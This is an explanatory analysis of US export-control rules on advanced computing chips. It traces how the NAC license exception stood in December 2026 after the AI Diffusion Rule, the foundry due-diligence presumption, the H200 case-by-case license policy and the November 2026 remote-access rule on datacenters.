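NAC still appears to be available in December 2026, in roughly the form that BIS gave it in April 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the clearest changes to section 740.8 of any later rule, but BIS never enforced that rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026. The other rules mostly affected NAC indirectly, for instance by changing which chips count as datacenter chips.

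### High-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a new paragraph, 3A090.c. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data quickly. Exporters had until December 31 to comply with these controls.

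NAC probably does not cover HBM sold on its own. BIS gave HBM a separate exception in section 740.25 of *15 CFR Part 740*, and a NAC notification must state the item's TPP and performance density, which a memory stack does not have. Section 740.8 could be read literally to include HBM, but an exporter would be unwise to rely on that reading. The section lists all of 3A090 as eligible except datacenter items that meet the parameters of paragraph .a, and memory can't meet those parameters because it does no processing.

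HBM inside a finished AI chip is a different matter, because the exporter classifies the chip as a whole.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The outgoing Biden administration used the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published on January 15, 2025, to try to manage where in the world advanced chips went. The rule required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any country and set quotas for many countries. For 3A090.b chips, the license requirement still applied only to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule also created several license exceptions, but none covered China.

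One of BIS's two changes to section 740.8 extended ACA, the exception that needs no notice, from groups D:1 and D:4 to every destination outside Macau and group D:5. BIS probably did this to cover fast gaming chips, which are in 3A090.a and would otherwise have needed a license even for Germany or Japan.

The second change was to the NAC notification. BIS added these items to the information an exporter had to provide:

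- every NAC clearance and license for advanced computing items that the end user had received in the past 12 months
- the chip's memory bandwidth
- whether the chips would go into a datacenter or computing cluster and, if so, the combined TPP of the finished cluster
- whether the cluster would serve only the internal needs of a company from the United States or certain allied countries, or also other companies and cloud customers

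BIS also published the questions the reviewing agencies would ask. The agencies would check whether the end user had worrying ties to a military or intelligence organization, and whether the chip had a TPP above 2,800 or a memory bandwidth above 1,000 gigabytes per second. They would also distinguish chips for a large cluster from samples and chips for single workstations.

BIS did not explain what would happen to a chip above those two figures. A cutoff at those figures would have removed much of what NAC offered, because the L40 and the RTX 4090, the two Nvidia chips that could use NAC under the 2023 thresholds, both have a TPP above 2,800. The bandwidth figure also shows that BIS had begun to consider memory bandwidth three months before it restricted the H20 partly for that reason, although 3A090 still did not measure memory bandwidth for processors.

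BIS expected the new criteria to speed up its reviews and lead it to approve "a greater percentage" of notifications within the initial period. It did not acknowledge more directly that the process had been slow or that it had turned many exporters away.

### Which text applied until November 2026?

The Diffusion Rule's version of section 740.8 formally applied from January 13, 2025, when the rule took effect, to November 19, 2026. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new compliance requirements. The announcement did not restore the earlier text, because BIS can amend a regulation only by issuing another rule.

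BIS still relied on parts of the Diffusion Rule. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters who had asked that they still needed a license to send .a chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries otherwise outside the controls. BIS had introduced this requirement in November 2023. The Diffusion Rule had only moved it, for .a items, from section 744.23 to section 742.6, which BIS cited as the legal basis.

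The same guidance told exporters to apply for licenses unless an exception listed in section 740.2(a)(9)(ii) was available. NAC was already on that list when the Bureau of Industry and Security added the newly separate ACA in April 2024. An exporter could therefore presumably still use NAC for an eligible chip going to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

It is less clear whether a NAC notification in this period had to include the extra information. BIS's promise not to enforce the rule seems to cover the additions, since they were new compliance requirements. But BIS could still object to any notification, and leaving out the memory bandwidth or cluster size gave it a reason to. The wider scope of ACA did not raise this problem, because it relaxed the rules and few exporters needed it while BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement.

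### The foundry presumption

On January 16, 2025, a day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on due diligence by chip manufacturers. Many chip companies design chips and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. BIS had found that some designers misstated what their chips could do, and that foundries often could not check. For instance, a designer could order a die that looked low-performance and have another company package it into a product above the 3A090 limits.

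This rule left section 740.8 alone but kept some chips from reaching it. It works as follows:

1. The chip is an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", meaning a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors.
2. The exporter is a foundry or a company that packages and tests chips for others.
3. BIS presumes that the chip is in 3A090.a and that the designer designed or marketed it for datacenters.
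4. NAC excludes any chip that fits both descriptions, so the exporter needs a license for China unless it can overcome the presumption.

Under the January 2025 text, a foundry could overcome the presumption by showing that the designer was trustworthy. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel. It also accepted "authorized" designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS. From April 13, 2026, a designer could be authorized only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying.

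If the designer did not qualify, the exporter could rely on the number of transistors. Either the foundry had to package the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies had to do it. That company then had to attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives no figure for 2028.)

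The transistor count is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion transistors, which is within the current limit, but a 350-square-millimetre die counts as 35 billion, which exceeds it.

A foundry that overcomes the presumption can classify the chip by its actual specifications, which may put it in 3A090.b, where NAC is available, or outside 3A090 altogether. Overcoming the presumption does not by itself make the chip eligible for NAC.

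The presumption hardly affects Nvidia, which is an approved designer. It matters much more to Chinese companies that design chips and have them made abroad. For example, a Chinese-designed datacenter chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a die of 600 square millimetres is a .b chip by its specifications, so the foundry could otherwise ship it to China under NAC. But BIS treats it as a .a datacenter chip, because the designer can't be approved or authorized and the die, made with the same process, would count as 60 billion transistors. For large chips of this kind, BIS had in practice closed the middle tier it created in 2023.

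### The H200 route

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a different route to China for chips well above the NAC band. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, over three times the 3A090.a limit of 4,800.

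The exporter still needs a license and must accept many conditions to get the more favorable review. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for US users. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

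An independent laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample that it chooses itself from each batch. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to come to the US first.

Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. A company that has shipped 200,000 units of a chip to US customers could send up to 100,000 to China and Macau combined. A chip made only for the Chinese market could not qualify because it would have no US shipments.

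The rule did not amend section 740.8. The two routes compare as follows for a sale to China:

| | NAC | H200 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenter chips | 3A090.b only | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |
| What the exporter files | Notification | License application with certifications |
| How BIS decides | Clears the sale unless it requires a license | Case by case |
| Quantity | Total in the notification | At most 50% of US shipments |
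| Laboratory test | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Shipments from other countries | Eligible | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese companies abroad | Eligible | Presumption of denial |

NAC is a much simpler procedure than applying for a license, but exporters cannot use it for the H200. The new policy can also help an exporter with a NAC-eligible chip, because it covers "less advanced chips". If BIS responds to a notification by requiring a license, the exporter can now ask for case-by-case review instead of facing a presumption of denial, provided that it ships from the United States and meets the other conditions.

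BIS expected the policy to bring in 100 more license applications a year, far fewer than the 3,000 NAC notifications it forecast in 2023. A license does not guarantee a shipment. Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licenses by the end of April 2026.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

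BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including several of its license exceptions. It restored the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept one of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions, for companies that develop, make or store chips. NAC and ACA are older than the Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule would not by itself remove them. BIS mentions neither in its summary of the new rule.

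BIS also narrowed the ways to overcome the foundry presumption for chip designers that are based, or have a parent company, in places to which advanced chip exports require a license. This further reduces the number of foundry-made chips that can qualify for NAC.

#### Five more countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Exporters don't need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report such sales. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries.

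An exporter can still use NAC in the five countries only for a company whose headquarters or parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

For other buyers, the relevant exception is ACA, and whether it applies depends on how section 740.8 now defines ACA's destinations. Under the worldwide wording of January 2025, an exporter could send an eligible chip to Singapore without a license or notice. The April 2024 wording covers only groups D:1 and D:4, which include none of the five destinations. If BIS restored that wording without adding the five, an exporter would need a license to send an RTX 4090 to Singapore, but could send the same chip to Vietnam without a license or notice, and to China after notifying BIS. BIS is unlikely to have wanted that result, but an exporter should check the current wording before relying on ACA.

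#### Datacenters that serve Chinese companies

The other new control closes a gap BIS had left open since 2009, when it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore use a third country to rent chips that an exporter would have needed a license to ship to it, as the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

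Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a datacenter will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. That equals 5,000 NAC-eligible chips with a TPP of 2,400 each, or about 760 H200s. The total includes linked datacenters that share workloads. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

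The new control is in part 744 and overlaps with NAC because it covers .b chips as well as .a chips. Under the April 2024 text of section 740.8, exporters cannot use NAC or ACA for a sale that needs a license under part 744. The only exemption is for section 744.23(a)(3). Unless BIS has added another exemption, neither exception is available for a sale the new control covers.

The control could also affect datacenters inside China. BIS describes its target as overseas datacenters that supply computing power remotely, but the control applies to datacenters "wherever located", which, read literally, includes a Chinese cloud provider's datacenter in China. On that reading, the provider could receive chips under NAC only until the computing power it offers Chinese customers reached 12,000,000 TPP, and beyond that the exporter would need a license. BIS may not have intended this, and it is accepting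 comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

Datacenters that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

### NAC in December 2026

Items in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 and the related .z paragraphs are eligible for NAC, except datacenter items that meet the 3A090.a parameters. In practice, NAC is for datacenter chips in the .b band and for gaming and other non-datacenter chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Diffusion Rule did not change the .b performance limits, as the summary in Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* shows.

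NAC covers exports to Macau, the D:5 countries, and companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed Cambodia from group D:5 on February 3, 2026, after the State Department lifted its arms embargo on the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also removed the United Arab Emirates from group D:4 in July, but this did not affect NAC because the country was never in D:5.

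The exporter must still notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment and wait for a confirmation number. BIS was still publishing filing guidance in August 2026. Exporters should check whether the November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's additions to the notification, because BIS rescinded most but not all of the Diffusion Rule. Even if they are no longer required, including the chip's memory bandwidth and the size of the cluster would take little effort and might answer a reviewer's question.

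Exporters still cannot use NAC for any sale that needs a license under part 746 or under any provision of part 744 other than section 744.23(a)(3). The part 744 restriction now excludes more sales than it did in 2024, including sales of chips for which BIS has sent the exporter a letter like the one Nvidia received about the H20, and probably also sales of chips for large datacenters that serve Chinese companies.
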